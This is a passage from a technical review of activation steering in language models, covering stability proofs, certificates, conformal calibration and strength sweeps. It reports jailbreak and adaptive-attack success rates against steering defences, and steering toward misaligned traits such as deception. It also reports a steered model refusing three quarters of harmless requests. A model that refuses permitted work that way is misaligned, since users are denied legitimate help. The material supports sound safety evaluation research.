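Tran and colleagues write this constant as α, but we use γ to avoid confusion with steering strength. The permitted loss shrinks as the activation approaches the boundary. With γ = 0.1, an activation that scores 0.5 may lose at most 0.05 in the next step, one that scores zero may not lose anything, and one that scores −0.5 has to gain at least 0.05.

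Tran and colleagues prove that their edit meets this condition, assuming that b is smooth and that a simple local equation describes how the activation moves over one step. Under that equation, a safe activation stays in the safe region and an unsafe one moves back toward it. The return can be slow. At their default of γ = 0.01, a violation that shrinks at the minimum rate takes about 69 tokens to halve, which is long enough for a model to write several harmful sentences.

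In the local equation, the controller can choose the movement freely, but in the model, the next activation at the edited layer depends on the next token, as with CLABS. BarrierSteer rechecks b at every token, so it can respond to an unexpected jump, but the theorem does not limit the jump's size.

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer as a defence against prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Across nine kinds of attack, it cut the average success rate from 51.2% to 0.8% in Ministral 8B and from 19.5% to zero in Gemma 2 9B. BarrierSteer's training data came from the same nine kinds of attack, although the harmful requests in the test were new. An adaptive attack, which optimizes its prompts against the defended model and was not used in training, still succeeded 19.6% of the time in Ministral and 53% in Gemma, compared with 74% and 70% without the defence.

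Raising γ in Qwen2 1.5B shows what the barrier condition leaves out. GSM8K in this table is the test of arithmetic word problems.

| γ | Adaptive attack success | Refusals of harmless requests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

The theorem applies equally to every steered row, but at γ = 1 the model refuses three quarters of harmless requests. GSM8K accuracy had already fallen by half at γ = 0.001, the smallest value tested, and plain vector addition caused a similar drop. In the other three models, the default setting changed GSM8K accuracy by less than 2 points.

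### From the measured signal to behaviour

None of these proofs covers toxicity, truthfulness or harm, which the researchers measured separately. Several of their results show how far the internal signal and the behaviour can diverge.

Skifstad and colleagues used A-LQR to steer stories toward football and church at the same time, with the same λ for both. At λ = 1, a judge model found football in 61% of the stories and church in 18%. At λ = 2.5, the figures were 90% and 62%. Targets that were equal in internal units therefore produced quite different amounts of the two behaviours, which only measurement could reveal.

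A feedback controller can also score well on the intended behaviour by ruining the text. Skifstad and colleagues gave a simpler PID controller the same internal targets as A-LQR and tested both on highly toxic prompts. At λ = 2, the PID controller reduced toxic continuations in Gemma 2 2B from 33% to zero, but the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.62 to 0.26, a sign of severe repetition. A-LQR left 2.4% of continuations toxic and kept that share at 0.62.

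BarrierSteer's results depend heavily on the classifier. Tran and colleagues trained separate classifiers for 14 kinds of risk in Qwen2 1.5B and combined them into one barrier. Harmful answers fell from 22.8% to 0.9% with neural network classifiers and to 2.9% with linear ones. The same theorem covers both versions, because it only guarantees that the activation stays within whatever boundary the classifier has learned.

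A classifier may also be less accurate during steering than on ordinary activations. BarrierSteer and the method of Cheng and Alonso both use the smallest sufficient edit they can find, which tends to leave activations close to the classifier's boundary. Classifiers are usually least reliable there, and the edited activations may not resemble any in the training data. An error rate measured on unsteered text therefore can't be combined with the stability proof to guarantee the model's behaviour. The error rate would have to be measured on the steered model, by checking how often it produces harmful text while the classifier rates its activations as safe.

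## Worst-case and statistical certificates

A certificate is a proof that a property holds throughout a stated range, or a statistical bound on how often it fails there, with the assumptions listed. A worst-case certificate covers every point in the range, including any that an attacker might look for. A statistical certificate covers inputs drawn at random from a given source and allows a small rate of failure. Passing tests is not enough to establish either kind without further assumptions.

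### Tests at points and bounds over a range

Suppose someone steers a model on one prompt at strengths α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, and the log-odds of a harmful answer are at most −3 in every test. They could still be higher at an untested strength, such as α = 0.85. A proven limit on how fast the log-odds change with α would bound them between the tested strengths. If the limit is 2 per unit of α, the log-odds can't exceed −2.9 anywhere in the range, because every strength lies within 0.05 of a tested one. The 21 tests, together with the limit, certify that bound for this prompt. If the proven limit is 2 million per unit, the same certificate requires about 20 million tests.

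*RealControlBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, includes a bound that limits curvature instead of slope. For a push of length B,

|actual change − linear prediction| ≤ ½MB²

M is the largest curvature of the measured score in any direction and at any point in the region around the push. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 per unit of length, so the linear model predicts that a push of length 8 raises it by 4. If M = 0.02, the error is at most 0.64 and the true rise is between 3.36 and 4.64. If M = 0.2, the error could be as large as 6.4, so the push might even lower the score, and the bound guarantees a rise only for pushes shorter than 5.

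Protecting another ability shortens this guaranteed length. If the target score and the protected score rise most steeply in directions 30 degrees apart, a push that leaves the protected score unchanged to first order raises the target score at half the maximum rate, which halves the guaranteed length.

M is hard to find. Computing the curvature at many activations is not enough, because M must also hold at all the activations in between, and *RealControlBench* gives no value of M for the models it tests. The analysis also covers only a single edit, at one layer and one token, so the bound does not apply to the paper's experiments, which keep steering over many tokens. The pushes in those experiments were not small either. For following simple writing rules, the best settings of the usual vector methods had relative doses of 0.5 to 1.5.

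The benchmark compares steering with prompting in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. When the prompt asked for a rule, such as writing in lowercase, the models followed it 90% to 96% of the time. With the best steering method for each model, they followed it 28% to 39% of the time, and no steering method produced a required closing sentence. These steering scores are probably too high, because the researchers chose each layer and strength on the same 200 questions they used for scoring. In tasks that required several rounds of tool use, the best steering method slightly outperformed prompting in each model, but no method completed more than 10.5% of the tasks. One steering method shortened Llama's reasoning by 23%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 34%.

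### Lipschitz bounds and bound propagation

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much a function can magnify a change in its input. If a layer has a constant of 1.5, two activations that enter it 1 apart leave it at most 1.5 apart. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a constant for the whole network. For 32 layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the product is about 430,000.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too high a bound, because it is accurate only when every layer stretches the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1.

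Attention makes the problem worse. It compares tokens by multiplying their activations together, so a small change has a larger effect when the activations are large. Unless their size is limited, no finite constant bounds how much a change can be amplified. The rescaling step before attention limits their size, but it is very sensitive to changes when an activation is small.

*From Small to Large* (Alokhina and Li, 2025) shows how quickly such constants can grow. It studies a different question, namely how much a transformer's output changes when it receives a finite sample of points instead of the continuous shape they came from. In the paper's experiments, the error shrank with sample size at the predicted rate. But the constants in the bound contain a factor of 16^(K+1) for K layers, which is about 5 × 10³⁹ for 32 layers. A proof can therefore predict a trend correctly and still give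 a bound too large to be useful for a deep model.

Bound propagation gives tighter results by working with a specific input. To certify strengths from 0 to 1, a program starts with the range of each number in h + αv, then computes the range of each later number from the ranges of the numbers used to calculate it. If the lower bound on the refusal token's logit is above the upper bound on every other token's logit, the refusal token is the most likely next token at every strength in that range.

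These ranges are often too wide because the program doesn't record how the numbers are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. Better versions bound each number by linear functions of the input, which cancel in this example. Attention still multiplies uncertain numbers together, so the ranges widen from layer to layer. If the final ranges overlap, the proof fails, even though the edit may be safe.

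Steering with a fixed vector is relatively easy to certify because only the steering strength α varies. A program can split the range of α from 0 to 1 into short intervals and certify each one separately. But each proof covers one prompt and one next token, so each different continuation needs another proof. Published demonstrations of bound propagation have mostly involved small text classifiers, not chat models with billions of parameters.

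The existing proofs about activation edits don't certify what a steered model will write. Skifstad and colleagues estimated the constant in their tracking bound from sampled prompts, and Cheng and Alonso's guarantee doesn't extend past the edited layer.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires no analysis of the layers, so it works for models of any size. One runs the model many times with random noise added to its input and takes the most common answer. The noise in each coordinate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, it remains the most common answer for every shift of the input shorter than

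σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33.

Smoothing a whole activation takes too much noise. Covering a push of length 8 with p = 0.99 requires σ = 3.44. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with that standard deviation typically has length 3.44 × √4,096, or about 220, which is more than five times the length of an activation of length 40.

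If the steering vector is fixed, only its strength α needs noise. Suppose a model draws α at random for each reply, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and at least 99% of its replies to one prompt are harmless. The certificate then guarantees that most replies to that prompt are harmless at any average strength between 0.42 and 1.58, though almost half could be harmful near the ends of that range. The guarantee is stronger closer to the centre, where at least 91% of replies are harmless at an average strength of 0.75 or 1.25.

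This certificate covers only a model that keeps drawing α at random. A model with α fixed at 1.1 could still fail every time if 1.1 lies in a narrow band of failures that the random draws seldom reach. The value of p also has to be estimated from a finite number of runs, so even this proof about a region depends on statistics.

### What a clean test record proves

If a steered model fails on a fraction q of inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%, so 300 tests without a failure rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

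Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 tests with no failures, and even then a model that handles 100,000 conversations a day could fail in 100 of them. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n.

The tests must be independent, so ten rewordings of one request count for less than ten different requests. The user must also fix the layer, vector and strength before testing begins. Suppose someone tests 20 strengths, each on 300 new prompts, and every strength has a true failure rate of 1%. Each strength has only a 4.9% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one shows none is 63%. Choosing that strength and quoting 3/n would be misleading. Raj likewise concludes that the usable range must be evaluated after the intervention is fixed.

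To keep the bound valid, the user can either test the chosen strength again on new prompts or divide the 5% risk of error among the 20 strengths searched. Dividing the risk raises the bound from 3/n to about 6/n, so 600 tests per strength without a failure would support the same 1% claim.

### Choosing a strength by conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses one set of test cases, called the calibration set, both to choose a setting and to limit its risk. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, states the standard rule. For steering, it amounts to choosing the largest α at which

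(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target failure rate

With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the rule allows at most 9 failures. With fewer than 99 cases, it can't certify any strength at 1%, even if no case fails.

The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as a failure. A user who could see all 1,000 cases, including the new one, could choose the largest strength at which at most 10 of them fail. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the probability that it fails at that strength is at most 1%. The real user can't see the new case and counts it as a failure, so they never choose a larger strength than this. If risk only rises with strength, their choice is at least as safe.

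This guarantee is weaker than the 3/n bound. The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, so the true failure rate after one particular calibration may be higher. If a single fixed setting fails nine of 999 tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.6% at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident of a rate below 1%, the user could accept at most 4 failures.

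*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to language generation, filtering tokens instead of changing activations. For each candidate token, a classifier estimates how likely the finished response is to be safe. If the estimate is below a threshold c, the method rejects the token and tries another.

The calibration set consists of safe responses that the model wrote without the filter. For each response, Einbinder and colleagues record the lowest score at any point in it. The filter would have interfered with that response only if its lowest score was below c, so raising c can only add interventions. They choose the highest threshold c that the rule allows, which for a 1% target again means at most 9 needless interventions in 999 responses. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, because a poor classifier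 leads to a lower threshold. In their experiments, the measured rate of needless interventions closely followed the target.

But the guarantee only limits how often the filter disturbs safe responses. On one dataset, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 76% to 93.5%, at a target that allowed it to disturb up to 85% of safe responses. The measured rate of harmful responses was still 6.5%, and the guarantee puts no limit on it.

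### New inputs and attackers

Conformal risk control assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose 5% of calibration requests involve code and fail 10% of the time, while the rest fail 0.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.98%, just within a 1% target. If the share of code requests rises to 20%, the failure rate becomes 2.4%, although the model has not changed.

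*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a correction for such shifts. The correction weights each calibration case by the frequency of its type among new inputs divided by that type's frequency in the calibration set. In the example, each code request counts four times. The proof assumes that the user knows these weights exactly, and its main error term is proportional to the largest possible weight. Weighting cannot help with a type of request that is missing from the calibration set.

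Steering can itself shift the distribution of conversations. In a long conversation, users respond to what the steered model has written, so conversations recorded at one steering strength may not represent those at another. Calibrating on whole conversations at each candidate strength would address this, but it would require collecting more data.

Attackers violate the assumption that prompts are drawn at random. If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, someone who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 63% chance of finding a failure. Someone who learns from each attempt can do much better. BarrierSteer, for example, stopped almost all attacks of the kinds in its training data, but an adaptive attack succeeded far more often. A worst-case bound would still hold against such a search, but only for the prompts it covers.

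### When risk falls as strength rises

Raising the threshold of Einbinder and colleagues' filter never lowers its risk. Steering may not behave this way, because a token's probability can rise and then fall as α increases, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for their simplified model. Angelopoulos warns that the standard rule "can fail arbitrarily badly" when the risk can both rise and fall.

The rule fails because a bad setting can pass by luck. Aldirawi and colleagues analyse an example with many unsafe settings and one safe one. Suppose 100 unsafe settings each fail on 20% of cases, independently, and the target is 10%. With 50 calibration cases, the rule allows 4 failures. Each unsafe setting has only a 1.9% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 85%, and in that case the rule picks an unsafe setting. The overall expected failure rate is 17%. With 200 calibration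 cases, the chance that any unsafe setting passes is below 1%. Neighbouring steering strengths tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, so luck probably matters less for steering than in this example.

The remedy is to give each case its worst result over all smaller strengths. A case then counts as a failure at α = 2 if it fails at any tested strength up to 2. This invented example has 999 calibration cases:

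| Strength α | Cases that fail at this strength | Cases that fail at this or any smaller strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 17 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 20 |

With a limit of 9 failures, the standard rule chooses α = 2, even though α = 1.5 exceeds that limit. The numbers in the last column can never fall as α increases, so the corrected rule stops at α = 1 and its guarantee is valid again. A new input then has at most a 1% chance of failing at one or more of the tested strengths up to the chosen one. An operating range requires this kind of guarantee, although it doesn't cover strengths between the tested ones.

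The correction can be very conservative. Aldirawi and colleagues tried it on a program that finds objects in photographs. Under the standard rule, the average error was close to the target, but the error exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits of the data. The correction reduced this to about 2%, but the program then listed an average of 12.6 possible objects per photograph instead of 5.1. In steering, the equivalent would be a much smaller α and a weaker effect.

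The paper's own method leaves the results as they are and lowers the target by a margin that accounts for the search over settings. With 100 settings and 1,000 cases, the margin is 5.6 percentage points, which is workable for a 20% target but rules out a 1% target. Even with 100,000 cases, the margin is 0.56 points, more than half of a 1% target. The paper also derives smaller margins for losses that vary little, which could help when failures are rare.

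Angelopoulos instead bounds the extra risk by how much the choice changes when one case is removed. For smoothly varying losses, his proof requires the measured risk to cross the target steeply and to stay well above it at all less cautious settings. A risk curve that rises with α and later dips back to the target, as in the table, would violate the second condition.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, accept a setting only if it and every safer setting pass on average. In the table, this rule also gives α = 1. They use it to decide how far a new model may depart from one already known to be safe. The setting is a cap on how many times more likely the new model may make any response. If no response is more than twice as likely as under the safe model, harmful responses can be at most twice as common, whatever happens inside the network.

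One could cap a steered model in the same way, since both it and the original model assign a probability to every response. But small changes accumulate over a long response. If steering makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely, so a tight cap would also block most of the intended effect.

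## Experiments that vary steering strength

A proof about steering has to simplify the model or stay close to one activation, but an experiment can test how the whole model behaves. In a strength sweep, researchers steer a model at several strengths and measure the intended effect and the damage at each. Sweeps provide most of the direct evidence on how far steering works. They also show that a setting can pass the tests used to choose it but fail others.

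### A sweep under a capability budget

Raj swept four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The seven behaviours included sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and accepting correction. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases, and every case went through the same steps:

1. Build a steering vector at every layer from one set of questions.
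2. On a second set, find the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, ignoring other abilities.
3. At that layer, try strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in the chosen direction, and measure accuracy on the three protected tests.
4. Keep the strength with the largest effect among those within the capability budget. If no strength qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
5. Freeze the layer and strength, and retest both behaviour and abilities on new questions. A failure never leads to a new choice.

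A setting passed the retest if the results showed, at 95% confidence, that the behaviour moved in the intended direction and that no score on a protected test fell by more than the allowed amount.

| Capability budget | Left unsteered | Steered | Survived the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Across all the chosen settings, steering shifted the probability of the target answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and by almost as much, 12.4 points, on new ones. Most failures occurred on the protected tests. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 passed the retest of abilities.

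The difference between 73% and 77% is too small to mean much with so few cases. The models also ranked differently at different budgets. Mistral did best at 1 point, where 4 of its 5 settings survived, and worst at 3 points, where 8 of 14 did.

### Why few settings survive a one-point budget

Raj applies the budget to a lower confidence bound, which is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy. A program recalculates the change 10,000 times, each time using questions drawn at random from those tested, with repeats allowed. The bound is the low end of the middle 95% of the results. A setting passes only if this bound is within the budget on all three tests.

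Suppose steering makes the model newly right on 30 of 1,500 questions and newly wrong on another 30. Accuracy is unchanged, with a standard error of √60/1,500, or about 0.52 points. The lower bound on the change is therefore about −1.01 points, so the setting narrowly fails a 1-point budget. With the same standard error, it could pass a 3-point budget despite a measured loss of almost 2 points.

At this rate of changed answers, a harmless setting would pass each test about half the time and, if the results were independent, all three about one time in ten. Raj notes that low survival with a 1-point margin may reflect cautious bounds rather than real damage. Reducing the margin to a quarter of a point would take 16 times as many questions, or 24,000 per test.

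Raj's selection method also contributes, because picking the strongest setting that passes favours settings close to the limit, including some that passed by luck. Even at 5 points, 13 of the 56 settings failed the retest.

### What the protected tests missed

Raj then ran further tests on the settings chosen under the 3-point budget. These showed the GSM8K loss mentioned earlier, which averaged 10.24 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose by 6.63%, so the steered models predicted ordinary writing less well. Raj measured perplexity on 32,768 tokens per model, and the increase followed the relative dose closely, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The arithmetic losses followed it less closely, with a correlation of 0.57.

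The effect on behaviour also carried over unevenly to new subjects. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, a median of 46.5% of that effect remained on the new subject. One Llama 2 vector reduced sycophancy by 13.2 points on research questions but only 0.8 on political ones. A Mistral vector had the opposite of its intended effect on the new subject, and a Llama 3.1 vector had more than twice its original effect.

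Some steered answers did not end within the length limit. Raj let the models write freely on 24 prompts per behaviour, then raised the limit to 4,096 tokens and reran any answer that had reached it. Llama 3.1 still failed to stop on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. The protected tests could not detect this because they score given answers and don't require the model to finish one. Raj removed these prompts before a judge model rated the answers, so the ratings exclude the worst failures.

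In the remaining answers, sycophancy scores averaged 1.35 out of 4 with downward steering, 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 with upward steering. Hallucination rose slightly with steering in either direction.

### Reliability across inputs and behaviours

The average effect of steering can be positive even when many inputs respond the wrong way. If steering raises the logit gap by 1.5 on two thirds of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average gap still rises by 0.67. In 2024, Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that the effect of a steering vector varied greatly between inputs, and that some behaviours were hard to steer at every layer and strength they tried.

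*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* follows up that result by testing 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of all inputs in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and one would expect 50% from a vector with no consistent effect.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem. The study compared seven ways of writing them, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the problem comes partly from how the model represents behaviours, and that a single direction captures some of them poorly.

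Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward a wider range of targets, 50 behaviours in all, at strengths from 1 to 20. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The target trait usually peaked at a low or moderate steering strength, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range.

The table compares their average trait scores for steering with those for a prompt that describes the same character or trait.

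| Target | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. The explanation is plausible, but they steered only one layer, and another layer might work better for public figures.

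They also found that the gap between a vector's positive and negative training examples did not predict its success (r = −0.045). *Understanding Unreliability* did find such a link, but it divided the gap by the spread of the examples. A gap of 2 separates two groups well if each has a standard deviation of 0.5, but hardly at all if each has one of 4. So both results can be right, and the size of the gap alone is a poor predictor of success.

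### Free text, with prompting as the comparison

Summaries make a harder test than multiple-choice questions, because the model has to write fluently and stay true to a source. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries in 13 models, at strengths from −5 to 5. Quality fell substantially at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated the same words. Toxicity was the hardest target, because steering produced it only at strengths where the text was already breaking down.

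Prompting barely damaged the summaries but usually had a weaker effect than steering in small models. In Llama 1B, a prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective.

Combining steering with a prompt gave the best balance at moderate strengths. In Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point, but only 0.5 when combined with a prompt. At higher strengths, however, the combination did more damage than steering alone.

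The broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to steering. It tested 23 methods of control, including prompting and retraining, on two Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. It combined eleven measures of damage, covering fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety, into one score. No activation-steering method had a stronger effect than the best prompting method without also doing more damage by this score. The result depends partly on giving all eleven measures equal weight, but it agrees with *RealControlBench*, where prompting was far better than steering at making models follow simple writing rules.

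Yang and colleagues also used English prompts to choose a strength for each method, then tested that strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These results are for the 2-billion-parameter model, and every quality is scored from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a trained steering method that sets its strength separately for each token.

| Method | Gain in target concept, English → other languages | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
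|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The mean-difference vector had the same effect in the other languages but did more than twice the damage. Someone who checked only the target concept would conclude that the chosen strength worked equally well in every language.

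### How a metric can hide failure

Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Raj measured how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote. Others measure how well a second model predicts text that the steered model wrote, which can be misleading when that text is repetitive.

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the scoring model gives the tokens. Ordinary prose might have a mean probability of 1/30, for a perplexity of 30. If the steered model repeats one word over and over, the scoring model soon gives that word a high probability. At 95% per token, perplexity is only 1.05, so the repetitive text looks better than ordinary prose by this measure.

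A fall in perplexity doesn't show whether steered text is good or repetitive. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models toward emotions at every layer, with pushes from 0.5% to 5% of the activation's length. Over this range, perplexity in the chat version of Gemma 3 1B fell from 60.5 to 19.6 because the output had collapsed into repeated words such as "contentment". Perplexity also fell in Gemma 2 2B, from 29.8 to 5.0, but Jeong classed that model's output as coherent. In Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose from 14.9 to 1,870 as the text became incoherent. Counting distinct word pairs helps to detect repetition, and Braun and colleagues found it their most sensitive measure of declining quality at moderate strengths.

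A score for the target behaviour can mislead too. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, steered two models away from sycophancy and tested them on 64 facts, each presented once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. They measured each model's preference for the correct answer in two ways, which gave four scores for each condition. Steering raised all four scores when the user was wrong but lowered three of them when the user was right, so it may simply have made the models more likely to disagree.

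Human raters then judged the models' written answers, and the ranking of the models reversed. Qwen3-14B had the only good result on the preference scores, but its written answers hardly improved. DeepSeek-V2-Lite did badly on both preference scores, but it stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no clear loss when the user was right. An automatic judge agreed too poorly with the human raters for its results to be conclusive. Its agreement score was 0.56, below the 0.80 that Luo and colleagues had required. Raj's free-text ratings came from a judge model that nobody had checked against human ratings.

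### Controls matched for size and for side effects

Steering might change a behaviour merely because it disturbs the model. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, but this is a weak comparison because a random vector may point in a direction that barely affects the model.

A better control is a random vector matched for side effects. Researchers use KL divergence to measure how much the real vector changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts, then adjust the strength of each random vector until it causes the same change. Raj's real vectors shifted the target behaviour by 12.4 points on average, while the matched random vectors shifted it by at most 1.4 points in any of the four models.

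Luo and colleagues found a larger effect from disturbance alone. In Qwen3-14B, their vector against sycophancy raised the logit gap by 4.23 and matched random vectors raised it by 1.12, so about a quarter of the effect could have come from pushing in almost any direction.

Another control swaps the positive and negative answers in a random half of the training pairs, which is meant to leave a vector with no consistent information about the behaviour. This control can fail when the differences between the paired answers are all nearly the same vector u. After the swaps, the differences cancel almost completely, leaving a short vector along u or directly opposite to it. Scaling it up to full strength brings back the original steering vector or its reverse.

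This happened often in Qwen3-14B. A quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The real vector failed the comparison with shuffled vectors at the strict threshold set in advance, but this is only weak evidence against it because the most effective controls were close copies of it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines with the result. The same problem may explain why Raj's vectors clearly beat the shuffled controls at only 53% of the Llama 3.1 settings, but beat random vectors of the same length at 91%.

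The audit also covered the inputs that responded worst. On at least seven of 128 test questions, the logit gap moved in the wrong direction by 1.5 or more, so the vector failed this part of the audit against all three kinds of control. Steering from English to French passed a similar test in both Qwen and DeepSeek, so a steering vector can meet the standard.

### Between and beyond the tested settings

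A sweep gives direct evidence only about the strengths it includes. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), Mistral 7B wrote usable text at every tested strength from −2.5 to 2.5 and none at −6, so its text became unusable somewhere between −2.5 and −6. Behaviour can also change abruptly over a small change in strength. When Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggression toward calm, doubling the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the measured probability of anger from 0.95 to 0.04. A sweep should therefore use smaller steps where its results change quickly.

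Limits found in one model do not carry over to another. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini stayed usable over a wider range of steering strengths than Mistral, although differences in raw strength may partly reflect different activation lengths. The few sweeps on much larger models give mixed results. Braun and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones kept their quality at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

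But size did not prevent large losses in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). One method of steering Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points at the chosen strength. The method steered any token that measured as insufficiently honest, which in this model included neutral text. The same method largely preserved the model's abilities when steering toward compassion. In SteerCheck, a vector meant to make Gemma 3 27B favour true answers had the opposite effect on new facts. None of these sweeps covers a model as capable as the best ones companies now deploy.

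A new vector needs its own sweep, even for the same behaviour in the same model. When Bas and Novak built a vegan persona vector from more examples, they could steer at higher strengths before quality collapsed. A limit set with one vector could therefore be too high for another built from fewer examples.

There are also too many abilities and behaviours that a vector might affect to test them all. Raj checked whether the angle between two steering vectors predicts how steering one behaviour changes another. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine of the angle had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change. The correlation fell to 0.04 when signs were ignored, so the angle weakly predicted the direction of a side effect and barely predicted its size.

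*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses such predictions to rank other behaviours by how much a vector is expected to move them, so that an auditor who can't test them all can start at the top. Side effects were common, with 38% to 53% of the measured ones statistically significant, depending on the model. A more elaborate predictor got the direction of large side effects right slightly more often than the cosine did in all three models, but none of the differences was clearly above zero. An auditor could use a ranking like this to choose tests, but not to conclude that untested behaviours at the bottom are unaffected.

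## Experiments on safety side effects

Steering can make a model more likely to help with a crime without lowering its scores on knowledge and arithmetic tests, because those tests contain no requests it should refuse. Researchers usually measure this effect by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. They use both plain requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

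### Which behaviours move together

Siu and colleagues ran the widest survey of side effects. They used five methods to steer Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, targeting harmfulness, hallucination or bias each time, and tested the steered models on 17 datasets. For methods that add a vector, they tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They scaled every vector to length 1, so the vector added at any layer had length at most 3, which is small compared with the activations wherever those are long.

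They measure side effects by squaring the change on each dataset outside the target, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so changes of 0, 0 and 9 points give 5.2. By this measure, reasoning changed by less than 2 points whatever they steered. Social behaviours, such as flattering users, and moral and political judgements changed most, by over 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other models. Testing only reasoning would have missed most of these side effects. The reasoning tests were also easy to pass, because the model only had to produce one token, the letter of an answer.

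The changes depended on the model. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering toward answering harmful requests made Llama much more biased but hardly affected Qwen's bias.

The table divides the improvement in the target behaviour by the side effects. A negative value means that the target behaviour itself got worse.

| Method | Hallucination: Gemma / Llama / Qwen | Bias: Gemma / Llama / Qwen |
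|---|---|---|
| Remove the mean-difference direction | −0.66 / 0.31 / 0.49 | 5.22 / 5.46 / 6.76 |
| Remove it and restore a typical value | −0.96 / 0.32 / 1.16 | 2.00 / 4.08 / 2.09 |
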